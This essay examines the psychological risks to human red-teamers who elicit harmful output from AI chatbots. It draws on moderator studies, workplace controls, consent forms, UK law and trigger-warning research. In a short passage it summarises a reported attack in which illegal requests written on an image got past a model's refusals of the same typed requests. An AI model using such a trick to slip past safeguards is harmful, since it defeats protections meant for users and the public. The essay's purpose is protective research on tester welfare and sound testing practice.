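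In both CORE-10 surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than monthly. At the single company, daily viewers scored 4.7 points higher than this least exposed group on a scale from 0 to 40, and 4.5 points higher than people who saw such material weekly or monthly. The two less exposed groups therefore hardly differed, which suggests that distress rises mainly when exposure becomes daily. However, moderators estimated their own exposure, and someone who is already struggling may notice or remember more distressing material than a colleague who reviews the same content.

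In the 2024 survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant after Spence and colleagues accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and whether moderators felt bad about taking breaks. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found that ongoing stress, negative thoughts and avoidant coping predicted PTSD and depression, including three months later. They argue that the amount of exposure alone does not determine the risk.

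That is a good reason to improve working conditions, but it does not show that the amount of exposure is unimportant. As Spence and colleagues acknowledge, trouble disengaging from the work may be a symptom of distress instead of its cause. Negative thoughts are also close to being a symptom of depression. If exposure makes people feel guilty or hopeless, researchers who adjust for guilt and hopelessness remove part of the effect they want to measure.

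The samples may be biased in either direction. The percentages would be too high if distressed moderators were more likely to answer a survey about distress, and too low if moderators who could not bear the job had already quit. The 80% response rate at the single company reduces the first problem but not the second, because nobody surveyed the people who had left. In the 2024 survey, distress did not increase with time in the job, which could mean either that moderators get used to the material or that the most distressed ones leave.

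How well these studies predict harm to red-teamers depends mostly on how many hours the red-teamers work. In the invented project, each tester works four hours a week, less than the minimum for joining Gauthier and colleagues' study, and handles only text. Moderators also deal with images and video, often under strict quotas. Moderators' rates of illness are therefore probably higher than the testers' would be, but they are the best available guide for a contractor who red-teams 30 hours a week or combines several smaller projects.

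### What red-teamers report

For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues studied red-teamers, moderators and data labellers in the summer of 2023. They surveyed 67 workers and interviewed 22, then showed their findings to 14 people in workshops. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming, most of them alongside other content work.

Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and said nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. But those who spent more hours a week with harmful content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer at a stretch (0.43). The number of hours accounts for only about 13% of the variation in sleep quality, and the length of each stretch for about 18%. These results come from the whole sample, which had far more moderators than red-teamers.

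The red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful content, in 90-minute stretches, whereas 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the red-teamers' hours were shorter because red-teaming was not yet an established full-time job. If so, studies of early red-teamers may understate the risk to people who now do it full-time.

One worker interviewed had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how the writers used language, then bring it back to the team. Some participants described moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that can follow doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. Another red-teamer found it reassuring to use a prepared list of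 prompts because they hadn't thought of the prompts themselves.

However, when Zhang and colleagues presented 11 such problems at the workshops, moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least. Only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, so this is weaker counter-evidence than it sounds. The study is also a poor guide to crowdwork, because more than three-quarters of the survey respondents were full-time employees, and all of them had access to professional support.

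Ganguli and colleagues give a more positive account of Anthropic's 2022 project, writing that their crowdworkers enjoyed attacking the model and did not experience significant negative emotions. But they report ratings only from a separate group who read the transcripts. These readers rated ten feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). Their ratings averaged 0.31 for upset and 0.24 each for ashamed and afraid. The highest average was 1.73, for attentive.

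These averages are encouraging, but they come from only 49 responses by 15 people. Ganguli and colleagues had meant to survey the readers after every 100 conversations, but they sent the questionnaire by hand and the replies were sporadic. An average of 0.31 across 49 responses totals about 15 points, which could come from 15 responses reporting slight upset, or from three at the maximum and one just below it. Even if the readers had been a random sample, a harm that affects one worker in 20 would have had a nearly 50% chance of affecting none of them.

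The readers also had unusually good conditions. Ganguli and colleagues paid them by the hour, let them preview and skip transcripts, and talked to them every day in a shared chat channel. They sent the questionnaire through the same channel, and one reader commented, "Happy to do more of these". Workers who hope for more tasks have a reason to answer positively, even in anonymous responses.

Attackers who disliked the work could stop after a single task. About 50 of the 324 produced most of the conversations, and they were presumably the ones who minded least. The project is fair evidence that people can do this work contentedly if they choose their own topics and can leave, but a board can't use it to predict what would happen to workers who had to write about self-harm for 12 weeks.

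Individual accounts can be much darker. Pendse and colleagues quote a *Boston Globe* article by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong about their own red-teaming. Selinger and Leong expected to remember one image, of a dead face hanging by its hair from someone's hand, "for way too long". Such a memory would resemble the intrusive memories that trauma films cause, but we can't tell from one anecdote how common these memories are or how long they last.

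### Whether acting the perpetrator adds harm

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teamers face a risk that moderators do not, because they help create the material. A tester who has to think and write like a racist might feel guilt or shame as well as fear or disgust, and might start to question their own character if they do it well.

The evidence nearest to red-teaming is a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study. In the original, an experimenter told participants to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to a person who made mistakes in a memory task. Slater and colleagues replaced that person with a computer-generated woman. Pendse and colleagues recount that participants knew she was not real, yet still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. When the woman communicated only by text, much as a chatbot does, the stress response was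 weaker but still present.

This shows that knowing a victim is artificial does not prevent a reaction, but not that the reaction causes lasting harm, since people also become stressed during an exam or a horror film. The woman was the victim of the shocks, whereas a chatbot that writes a racist joke on request is more like an accomplice.

Research on veterans better separates the effects of committing violence from the effects of seeing it. Several studies found that US veterans who had killed people in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for the veterans' exposure to violence. Pendse and colleagues also point to slaughterhouse workers, who have higher rates of depression and anxiety. But both cases involve real killing, whereas a red-teamer who types a threat to a chatbot knows that it has hurt nobody.

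Moral injury doesn't settle the question either. Its definition includes witnessing, so moderators can suffer from it too. It also depends on people believing that they have done wrong, and red-teamers may believe that they have done good. Ganguli and colleagues report that their workers felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful. Red-teamers may find that belief hard to sustain if they never hear whether the developer fixed anything. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' workshops strongly agreed that they lacked this kind of closure, and in the 2024 moderator survey, people who received feedback on the value of their work were less distressed.

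The argument also fits some kinds of red-teaming better than others. The contractors who posed as teenagers for Meta were playing potential victims, so they had less reason to feel guilty, but they may have had to imagine being suicidal to write convincingly.

A direct test would randomly assign some people to write attacks and others to read the resulting conversations, then follow both groups for several weeks. None of the studies above did this. Anthropic's project had both kinds of worker, but Ganguli and colleagues did not assign them at random, and they reported ratings only for the readers.

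Until someone runs such a test, the claim is plausible but unproven. The cautious course is to assume that writing attacks is at least as risky as reading them. A board should also check that any questionnaire covers guilt and shame, because general measures of distress, such as the CORE-10, are not designed to measure them separately.

### From one session to forty-eight

Suppose a psychologist shows a volunteer 80 pictures for six seconds each, and a quarter of them are unpleasant. The volunteer spends two minutes looking at unpleasant pictures. In the invented project, each tester has 1,200 conversations over 12 weeks, at 25 an hour. If one conversation in ten turns harmful, the tester spends 4.8 hours on harmful conversations, 144 times as long as the volunteer spends looking at unpleasant pictures.

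The harm may not be 144 times as great, because testers spend much of each conversation typing or waiting, and text probably affects most people less than a photograph does. Testers may also get used to the material, or it may wear them down. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees felt both hardened and hypersensitive.

The time between exposures may matter more than the total. Volunteers who watch a trauma film can have intrusive memories for three to seven days, which then fade, partly because the volunteers do not watch another film. A tester with four sessions a week never has more than three free days in a row. Anyone who reacted to the work as strongly as volunteers react to a film would start most sessions before the last session's effects had worn off. This might explain why daily exposure stood out in Spence and DeMarco's results, although a survey taken at one point in time cannot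 confirm it.

The laboratory studies justify approving a single session in which healthy adults agree to spend an hour eliciting hateful or violent text and can leave without losing anything. A board has no good reason to expect lasting harm to most of them.

The same studies do not justify 48 sessions. They provide little evidence about people whom researchers screened out or who left early, and their results are less reassuring about people who already have PTSD symptoms. They also do not cover workers who dread a session but need the money.

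For a full-time red-teaming job, a board should expect a substantial minority of workers to develop symptoms, as content moderators do, unless the employer can show why its workers would fare better. A project of four hours a week involves more exposure than a laboratory study but less than a moderator's job, and no study shows how much harm that amount causes. A board could approve the first two weeks of such a project and ask for evidence of how the testers are faring before allowing the rest.

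A small pilot without complaints would not be enough to show that the work is safe. If the work seriously harmed one tester in 20, there would be about a 60% chance that a pilot with ten testers harmed none of them. With all 40 testers, the chance would still be 13%. A pilot that lasts one session cannot detect harm that builds up over weeks, however many people take part.

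## Cutting exposure before asking for consent

After a board has estimated how much harm a project might do, and before it turns to the consent form, it should make the company show how much of the exposure the test needs. Research ethics and occupational safety both put the steps in this order.

### Two versions of the same order

Under the Common Rule, investigators minimise risk by choosing procedures that suit a sound research design and do not expose people to unnecessary danger. This is why UMass asks researchers to explain why unpleasant pictures are essential. Participants then decide only whether to accept the remaining risk. If milder pictures would have answered the research question, participants who agreed to see harsher ones took an unnecessary risk, however well they understood it.

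Occupational safety specialists rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. Eliminating the hazard ranks first, followed by substituting something less dangerous. Engineering controls, which put a barrier between the worker and the hazard, rank third. Administrative controls, such as rotas, training and warning signs, are fourth, and protective equipment is last. The ranking favours measures that work whatever the worker does over those that can fail when someone is tired, rushed or badly trained.

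Consent does not appear in the hierarchy. A content warning would count as an administrative control, near the bottom, and an opt-in adds little if the worker cannot afford to refuse. Research ethics and occupational safety both require whoever runs the work to reduce the danger before anyone else has to cope with it. Research ethics also requires them to judge whether the knowledge is worth the remaining risk. Occupational safety covers staff, so a company can apply it without first deciding whether red-teamers are research subjects.

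Red-teaming is meant to find harmful replies, so a company cannot remove them from the exercise, but it can often avoid having a person read them.

| Control | In a workshop | In red-teaming | If a tester must read the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Stop using a toxic solvent | Drop tests whose answer is already known | Still works |
| Substitute | Use a milder solvent | Use automated attackers and graders, or text instead of images | Works only in part |
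| Engineer | Fit an extractor hood | Blur images, remove colour, mute sound | Mostly fails for text |
| Organise | Rotate staff | Divide severe topics among more people | Lowers each person's share, not the total |
| Protect the person | Issue respirators | Train testers to cope | Leaves exposure unchanged |

### Which tests need a person

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team. The team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free software toolkit that varies prompts, runs multi-step attacks and scores the replies. The team still relies on people to identify new kinds of harm, judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine, and work out what counts as harmful in another culture. Human testers also assess how a chatbot responds to someone who is grieving or thinking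 about self-harm, partly by noticing whether the replies make the testers themselves uncomfortable.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, automated graders work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, and less well in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. This helps, because the graders are most reliable on some of the material that people least want to read. An expert who checks whether a chemical recipe would work may find the job tedious, but is less likely to find it distressing. The exception is self-harm, where the material is upsetting and grading it requires subtle judgement.

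The assessment dates from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so fewer tasks probably need a person now. A task designer can check whether a task still does by having a current model and a few people grade the same small sample. If their grades match, the designer has no good reason to make people grade the rest.

Some exposure is unnecessary even when a person has to make the first discovery. Suppose a client orders 500 conversations about self-harm, and the first 50 show that the chatbot often gives dangerous advice. The client may want the other 450 to measure how often it fails or to collect examples for training a fix, but software can repeat a successful prompt hundreds of times and generate variations on it. The Microsoft team alternates rounds of testing and repair, which suggests that testers should stop when they have found a serious fault and start again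 once the developer has tried to fix it, instead of documenting the same fault for weeks.

Small design choices also affect exposure. In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers saw two replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one. That gave the researchers useful comparisons, but a company that only wants to know whether an attack succeeded can halve the reading by showing one reply at a time.

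Testers can easily use text instead of images when the model produces both and the question is whether it will help. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that takes in pictures and replies in text. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the same instructions were written on top of an image. The testers found a serious weakness in how the model handled images without looking at disturbing ones. Text can't replace images when the question is what an image generator will draw.

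Cutting topics from a red-teaming exercise limits what it can find. Feffer and colleagues found that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected how often attacks succeeded almost as much as the choice of model did. They conclude that an exercise cannot show the absence of harms that testers were not told to look for. A company that leaves out self-harm to spare its testers has to test for it in some other way, or admit that it does not know how its chatbot handles the topic.

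### What automation leaves for people to read

Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models. They had 20,812 usable replies, too many to read, so they had another model score each on a ten-point scale. It rated about 17% of the replies, roughly 3,600, as successful attacks. Human testers working at the invented project's pace of 25 conversations an hour would have needed 900 hours to make all 22,500 attacks.

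The researchers still read some of the output, which contained accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They write in their ethics statement that the simulations had no human participants and so raised none of the concerns about consent or exposure that a study of people would. But they also warn that people who review automated output face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers. These claims are consistent only because research ethics does not count the researchers as participants.

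Automation can reduce the total harm while making the remaining jobs worse, because it can concentrate the exposure. In the invented project, one conversation in ten turns harmful, so a tester sees two or three harmful replies an hour. A reviewer who reads 25 transcripts an hour, all flagged as harmful by a machine, may see 25, and would reach a tester's 12-week total of 120 in under five hours. Qian and colleagues see a similar trend in data work generally, where the tasks left for people become more complex and sensitive as companies automate the routine ones.

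Exposure falls most when people read a sample of the transcripts the grader flags instead of all of them. Suppose software carries out all 48,000 conversations in the invented project and the grader flags 4,800. A reviewer reads 200 of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random, and agrees with the grader on about 90% of them. The company then knows the grader's accuracy on flagged transcripts to within about four percentage points, without anyone reading the other 4,600.

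The grader may also have missed harmful transcripts. If the reviewer reads 200 of the 43,200 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing harmful, up to about 1.5% could still be harmful, or around 650. Reading 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3%, or 130. The extra reading takes time but causes little distress, since nearly all of these transcripts are harmless. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the transcripts the grader didn't flag rather than the ones it did.

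### A few people or many

Some severe material will remain, and the designer must decide who handles it. Suppose that 4,800 of the invented project's conversations concern the worst topics and need a person. If all 40 testers share them equally, each handles ten a week, which takes 24 minutes. If four testers do them all, they will work on nothing else for all 12 weeks.

Whether to expose a small group or a large one depends on how the harm arises. If one person in 20 reacts badly to any exposure, giving the material to 40 people would harm two of them on average, whereas giving it to four would probably harm nobody. A small group is also easier to support, which is partly why Ganguli and colleagues had fewer people read transcripts. But if harm builds up with repetition, a small group is the wrong choice. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, distress seemed to rise mainly when exposure became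 daily.

The designer should therefore assign the severe work to just enough testers that no one has to do it daily. With 12 testers, each would spend about 80 minutes a week on it, which fits into two sessions, and the other 28 would never see the severe material.

### Blurring, greyscale and the problem with text

Engineering controls for disturbing images are fairly well developed. Qian and colleagues list greyscale, blurring, hiding facial expressions and muting sound. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested greyscale and blurring on content reviewers doing their normal work. Greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. A year later, Das, Dang and Lease compared six interfaces with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Blurring that workers could control reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate.

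These are good reasons to make greyscale and adjustable blurring the default for anyone who tests an image generator. Both are inexpensive, and a tester can switch them off when a detail matters. But a tester who feels better during the work could still develop PTSD months later, so a board should not let testers view more images just because they are grey.

These controls work for images because a moderator can often tell that a blurred picture shows a bloody injury without seeing the wound. Most red-teaming produces text, which can't be read when it is blurred. Whether a reply encourages suicide or merely discusses it may depend on a single phrase, which the tester has to be able to read.

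Software could provide partial equivalents by masking slurs, hiding each reply until the tester clicks on it, or summarizing it in one line so that the tester opens only the doubtful cases. These measures suit a reviewer who grades finished conversations better than a tester who is still attacking, because the attacker must usually read one reply closely to write the next prompt. An interface also can't protect testers from what they write themselves, though a prepared list of prompts may help a little.

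For text, a company therefore has to rely mainly on the top of the hierarchy and on sharing out the work. Qian and colleagues complain that many protective measures start only after harm has occurred. Resilience training starts earlier, but it also doesn't reduce how much people have to read.

### Material that no consent can make lawful

The law on sexual images of children exists to protect the children, so a tester's agreement makes no difference to it. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that making, possessing or distributing such images is already illegal, even if they are made by AI, and that AI-made images often show real children. Lord Hanson, the minister who presented the testing proposals to the House of Lords, said in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) that testers could face prosecution for creating illegal images during testing.

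Developers therefore cannot check whether a safeguard works without risking the offence it is meant to prevent. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, allows a government minister to create legal defences for people the minister authorises to test technology for this purpose. It also covers testing for extreme pornography and for sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent.

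But before anyone can test under the section, the minister must make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and then authorise particular testers. Until the minister has done both, a company should assume the old prohibition still applies to its testers. The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to produce abuse images. That offence was not yet in force in August, but the images themselves are illegal regardless.

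Switching to text may not solve the problem. The offences that the new defence could cover include possessing advice on how to abuse children sexually, so a tester who persuaded a chatbot to write such a guide might commit an offence by keeping it. A designer should get legal advice in every country where testers work before the project starts. The designer should also tell the testers what to do if a model produces illegal material by accident, because saving it as evidence could itself be an offence.

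Testers' welfare has had less attention than their legal position. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), which announced the plan, promised a group of experts to help design safeguards, including ones to "support the wellbeing of researchers involved". Lord Hanson also promised strict operational safeguards. But sections 111 and 112 do not mention welfare. They let the minister attach conditions to an authorisation, and the government expects these to be mainly technical, according to its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*.

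The conditions could still include limits on exposure and access to psychological support. An organisation that ignored them could lose its authorisation or, if the regulations created an offence, pay a fine. That would give these testers stronger protection than most red-teamers have, because a private company can usually ignore research ethics without penalty. It is also unclear whether an authorisation given to a developer would cover a contractor hired through a vendor, and no such contractor should do the work until the regulations settle this.

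### When exposure is justified

A board should let a company ask people to opt in only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Can the tester lawfully produce and keep the material?
2. Would the developer do something different depending on the result?
3. Have the designers tried software, existing results and milder material, and found that none of them answers the question?
4. Will people read only as many harmful replies as the answer requires, with nobody doing the severe work daily?
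5. Is the answer worth the harm that the board still expects?

If the second answer is no, the company should cancel the test, even if it has plenty of volunteers.

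## Telling people what they will see

Once a board accepts that people must read some of the material, the company has to describe it well enough for testers to decide whether they want the work. A research consent form is a good model for most of this description, but not for the part about distressing material, because nobody can list a chatbot's replies in advance.

### The consent form, rewritten for red-teaming

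The Common Rule, in the text HHS provides, requires an investigator to start the consent form with the key information, use language the reader can understand, explain facts instead of merely listing them, and give people enough opportunity to discuss what they have read. The form can't waive legal rights, appear to waive them, or release anyone from liability for negligence. An IRB can let an investigator omit some of the form's individual items, but it can't relax these general conditions unless it waives consent altogether.

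The table lists the main items and how each could be adapted for the invented project, in which 40 testers each work 48 one-hour sessions over 12 weeks.

| Item in a research form | Version for red-teaming | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, duration and procedures | What the client is testing, the 48 sessions, and what testers will write as well as read | Yes |
| Foreseeable risks and discomforts | Topics, media, likely number of severe replies, and effects such as unwanted memories or guilt | Only in part |
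| Expected benefits | What the developer has agreed to do with the results | Yes |
| Alternative procedures or treatments | Other work the tester could have instead | Only with a new meaning |
| Confidentiality | Who can connect a tester's name with their prompts | Yes |
| Compensation and treatment for injury | Whether the company pays for counselling, and for how long after the contract ends | Yes |
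| People to contact | A named person for questions and one for reporting harm | Yes, but several companies may be involved |
| Voluntary participation | What happens to a tester's other work if they refuse or stop | Only if refusing costs nothing |
| Later use of the data | Whether anyone may publish the prompts or train models on them | Yes |
| Risks nobody can yet foresee | A statement that some replies may be worse than any in the pilot | Yes |
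| Significant new findings | A promise to tell testers when topics, models or the number of severe replies change | Yes |

The rule requires the item on injury and the last two items only in some studies, but a red-teaming form should always include all three. Symptoms may appear after a contract has ended, when an independent contractor has no employer to turn to. A company that offers no help must say so, and some people will sensibly turn down the work when they read that.

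The risks are the hardest item to rewrite. Skilled testers tend to get more distressing replies, so the company can't promise everyone the same exposure. It has to describe what a typical tester sees and warn that skilled testers see more.

The statement about unforeseeable risks helps with this, although its mention of harm to an embryo or fetus suggests that the drafters had medical treatment in mind. A company should not use the statement to cover things it could have found out, such as the characters that testers will play or, from a pilot, roughly how often the replies turn severe.

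### How much detail people want

*Worker Discretion Advised* gives the most direct evidence on what workers want to know. Qian and colleagues asked 29 task designers, crowdworkers and platform representatives to help design better warnings, meeting each person individually for about an hour. They kept the groups apart so that workers could speak freely about the people who hire them, but sometimes shared anonymised comments from earlier sessions. Participants described a real task, imagined an ideal way of disclosing its risks, and then criticised mock-ups. The researchers used placeholders instead of showing hate speech in the mock-ups.

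The mock-ups had three levels of detail. The least specific only labelled a task as sensitive, or as explicit or disturbing. The middle level gave the category of content, the medium and some keywords. The most specific added examples and a severity scale. For the invented project, a middle-level warning might read "Text: racist abuse, threats, torture". The most specific warning would also describe a typical reply and rate its severity at, say, four out of five.

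Workers generally wanted specific warnings. One wanted to know what a task's images contained before deciding whether to do it. Another had abandoned a task with an inadequate warning because the content was too "brutal". Some cared more about whether a task looked fun or paid well than about its warning.

Several task designers feared that a detailed warning would deter workers. Others felt obliged to include at least a basic warning, and one designer argued that describing the task accurately must come before worrying whether enough people will do it. The platform representatives wanted to protect workers, keep both workers and task designers on the platform, and limit their own liability. One representative said that asking new workers whether they would accept sensitive content "gives the company or the employer some cover".

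Participants did not agree on what "sensitive" means. One task designer thought it meant private information about workers. Another applied it to subjects such as cyberbullying, which upset people who have experienced them, and a third thought of Netflix's notices about nudity, violence and drugs. One worker described being upset by a task that its designer had apparently not considered sensitive. A platform representative said that severity is subjective and varies greatly between cultures.

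If a designer and a tester understand "sensitive" differently, the tester can agree to the work without knowing what it involves. Naming the specific content avoids most of this problem. People who disagree about how severe a racist joke is can still decide whether they want to spend an afternoon reading racist jokes.

Task designers wanted the final say over their warnings, though many would have welcomed suggestions from software. One designer would tend to add a warning if told that nine out of ten similar tasks had one. A tool like that could prompt careless designers to add warnings, but it would also spread whatever wording was already common, even if that wording was vague.

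The study's sample is small and probably includes few workers who had left the field. People who care about worker welfare may also have been more willing to join. The study shows what people say they want from a warning, but it did not test whether detailed warnings lead to better decisions.

### What task designers write now

The 23 task designers whom Qian and colleagues interviewed for *Locating Risk* worded their warnings very differently. One thought an accurate description of the task was enough. Another put "toxicity" and "minority groups" in a keyword field, but also stated that the task involved hate speech or stereotypes and explained why this might be distressing. A third mentioned possible "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. A fourth warned workers that the task might provoke feelings such as fear and depression.

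Some designers worried that warning workers would prime them, changing their answers by telling them what to look for. One designer, whose workers labelled bias in job advertisements, preferred to mention the subject only in general terms. Another suggested presenting a task as collecting opinions about a computer system, without saying up front that it concerned sensitive topics. A third would have left the warning out at first and introduced it the second or third time, because newcomers can find such material overwhelming. But newcomers most need a warning, since they know least about the work.

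Other designers believed that warnings improved the data. One had noticed more short, vague answers when workers weren't warned adequately. This is one person's impression, and workers give short answers for many reasons.

Priming is hardly a concern in red-teaming, though it is a reasonable one when a researcher wants to know whether people notice bias without help. A tester told to make a chatbot produce racist abuse already knows what to look for, so naming that subject in the consent form gives nothing away. The exception is an exercise in which people chat normally while the company watches for harmful replies. Even then, the company can warn people that they may see hateful or violent text without revealing which fault it is looking for.

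Nineteen of the 23 designers had used Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants. Prolific tells researchers to select a content warning when they set up a study, so that people see it before deciding whether to take part. It recommends a broad warning in the study description and a more detailed one in the consent form, because too much detail at the start could itself be upsetting. It also recommends limiting such studies to people who have said they are comfortable with this kind of content. Finally, it advises researchers to preview the whole study and compare it with a common content policy such as Google's, because they may have become used to the material while designing the study.

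Prolific asks researchers to be particularly careful with generative AI because they cannot fully control what it shows people. They remain responsible for whatever appears and should warn participants. If a warning would affect the study's design, however, Prolific suggests they may need to recruit people who have said they don't mind being deceived. This is a poor substitute for a warning when the material is severe, since someone who is happy to be misled about the purpose of a memory test has not agreed to read about torture. The APA's code would not allow it either, because it forbids deception about research likely to cause severe emotional distress.

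In its 2024 paper on external red-teaming, OpenAI acknowledges that the work can harm testers psychologically and lists informed consent, mental health resources and fair pay among its protections. These are sensible commitments, but "informed consent" could mean either a vague notice or a detailed form, so testers would need to read the document to judge how well this commitment protects them.

### Whether warnings put people off

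Experiments give little support to the idea that a warning makes material less upsetting for people who choose to see it. Designers tend to expect this effect, and they also expect a warning to let people choose whether to see the material at all. The experiments also suggest that warnings put off fewer people than designers fear.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies comparing people who had received a warning with people who had not. According to *Caution*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the results, both groups viewed the troubling material at about the same rate in the five studies of avoidance. In some circumstances, a warning made people more likely to look.

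People expect warnings to have a much larger effect than they do. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead other students to do so. But in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (Kimble, Flack and colleagues, 2021), more than 96% of 355 students read a passage describing physical and sexual assault, although they could have chosen a harmless one. Task designers who expect a warning to make workers avoid the material may be making the same mistake as the students.

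These experiments do not quite test recruitment. Participants had usually already joined a study and were deciding only whether to view a few minutes of material, whereas a tester must decide about 48 hours of it. Agreeing to read one passage risks little. A warning might well deter more people from a 12-week project, but no study in the meta-analysis tested that.

Even if half of all applicants refused, a company that needed 40 testers could invite 80. It would spend more on recruitment but avoid hiring people who would rather not do the work. A more serious problem is that a warning about racist abuse may deter people who have suffered it and would be good at recognising its subtler forms. Several designers in Qian and colleagues' co-design study said they needed a diverse group of workers. A company can offer people who have suffered such abuse milder tasks or fewer sessions, but it should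 not make the warning vaguer to recruit them.

A warning can also be worthwhile without changing many decisions. If it led only 4% of testers to refuse, that would be one or two of the 40, and they might be the ones the work would have harmed most.

A warning gives people a choice only if they believe they are allowed to refuse. In the first experiment in *A nervous wait* (2023), participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk scrolled through an imitation Instagram feed. Blurred screens with a warning covered the negative images, and participants could uncover an image or move on. The researchers excluded 34 of the 300 participants who had uncovered images for reasons such as thinking they had to. Workers who depend on good ratings could easily make the same assumption, so a company should state that refusing a topic does not count as poor work.

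### Whether warnings soften the distress

In the nine studies in the meta-analysis that measured reactions to the material, warnings did not change how distressed, afraid or anxious people felt. In five studies, people who had read a warning felt more anxious beforehand. Vague and specific warnings had similar effects. The researchers discuss their results in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, which reports that the studies had over 7,000 participants and that nearly all the results came from samples that included trauma survivors.

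This last finding does not contradict the workers who wanted more detail, because they mainly wanted it to decide whether to take a task, while these studies mostly measured how people felt when they saw the material. A warning such as "Text: racist abuse, threats, torture" may leave the material just as distressing as "sensitive content" does, and still be far more useful to someone choosing between jobs.

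*A nervous wait* separates the effect of the warning from the effect of what follows. In the second experiment, 203 people saw 20 covered images among 40 harmless ones and could not uncover them. Some saw blurred screens with a warning, and others saw plain grey covers. Anxiety rose slightly in the warning group (by about 0.4 standard deviations) and hardly changed in the other. The difference remained when the analysis included only people who believed the covers hid something unpleasant.

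In the third experiment, 220 people saw the negative images, either with or without a warning screen first. Anxiety rose much more than in the second experiment, and by a similar amount in both groups. The warning did not reduce the anxiety the images caused, nor did it detectably increase it.

A designer should therefore give testers a detailed warning when they have a decision to make, such as before they sign up or start a new topic, but not before every conversation. Testers in the hypothetical project would otherwise read 25 warnings an hour about material they have already agreed to see. If the interface hides each reply until the tester clicks on it, a plain cover is probably better than one with a warning.

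Participants spent only minutes in these experiments. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a mental health website's review of the meta-analysis, notes that most of the studies had one session and measured reactions immediately. Little is known about the effects of repeated exposure to warnings or to the material. Testers might stop noticing a daily warning, or the small rises in anxiety might add up.

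Warnings don't soften distress, possibly because they tell people they may be upset without telling them what to do about it. Bridgland told the Association for Psychological Science that people need more strategies than a warning alone provides, and she is studying whether training in managing emotions would help. She still uses warnings in her classes, but tells students that the warning won't change how they react. A company could be equally frank with its testers. A board should not lower its estimate of harm because a project has a good warning.

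The opposite worry is that a frank consent form might cause distress by leading people to expect it. Stirling tested this in three experiments with the risk warnings used in trauma research. The warnings did not make participants expect the side effects they described, and did not cause distress or other bad outcomes. This is reassuring, but people often skim consent forms, so the warnings may have had no effect because participants didn't read them.

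Being frank also means not exaggerating the risk. *Informed consent content in research with survivors of psychological trauma* describes a review of dissertations in which more than a third of the consent forms presented the risk as severe, well above the reviewers' ratings. Such a form may protect the university, but it misleads participants about the risk. If a company warns every tester of PTSD, testers will find it harder to distinguish a job with one hour of mild insults from one with 30 hours a week of material about torture.

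### What "1 in 100" means

One platform representative in Qian and colleagues' co-design study suggested putting numbers in warnings, such as telling workers that their likelihood of seeing a type of harmful content is "1 in 100". The representative thought this would also attract more workers. *Side Effects May Depend on the Framing of a Warning*, a thesis, provides some indirect evidence for using numbers. In its study of nausea caused by virtual reality, people who received a general warning felt sicker than those who received one with statistics. But nausea is very different from distress, and the better argument for numbers is that they help people decide.

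But it is unclear what the 1 in 100 in the suggested warning refers to. It could mean that one conversation in 100 produces a severe reply, which would be a small part of the one in ten that turns harmful in the invented project. If so, and if each conversation carries the same independent risk, a tester has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one severe reply in a 25-conversation session (1 − 0.99²⁵).

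| Period | Conversations | Chance of at least one severe reply | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 25 | 22% | 0.25 |
| One week | 100 | 63% | 1 |
| Whole project | 1,200 | Over 99.99% | 12 |

Every tester will almost certainly see severe replies, about 12 of them over the 12-week project, though a warning of "1 in 100" makes the risk sound small. Together, the 40 testers would see about 480. The "1 in 100" rate is accurate, but a tester deciding whether to take part needs to know how many severe replies to expect.

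The chance of seeing severe material also depends on whether its rate is measured per conversation or per reply. If testers see two replies at each turn, as in Anthropic's 2022 project, and each conversation has four turns, a session of 25 conversations contains 200 replies. The chance of seeing at least one severe reply in that session is 22% if one conversation in 100 contains one, but 87% if one reply in 100 is severe.

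Real conversations are also not independent. A tester who discovers a weakness will keep using it, so severe replies tend to cluster, with several in some sessions and none in others. Testers also differ in skill. One who can get a severe reply in three conversations out of 100 has a 53% chance of seeing one in a session and can expect 36 over the project. The company should state a range as well as an average.

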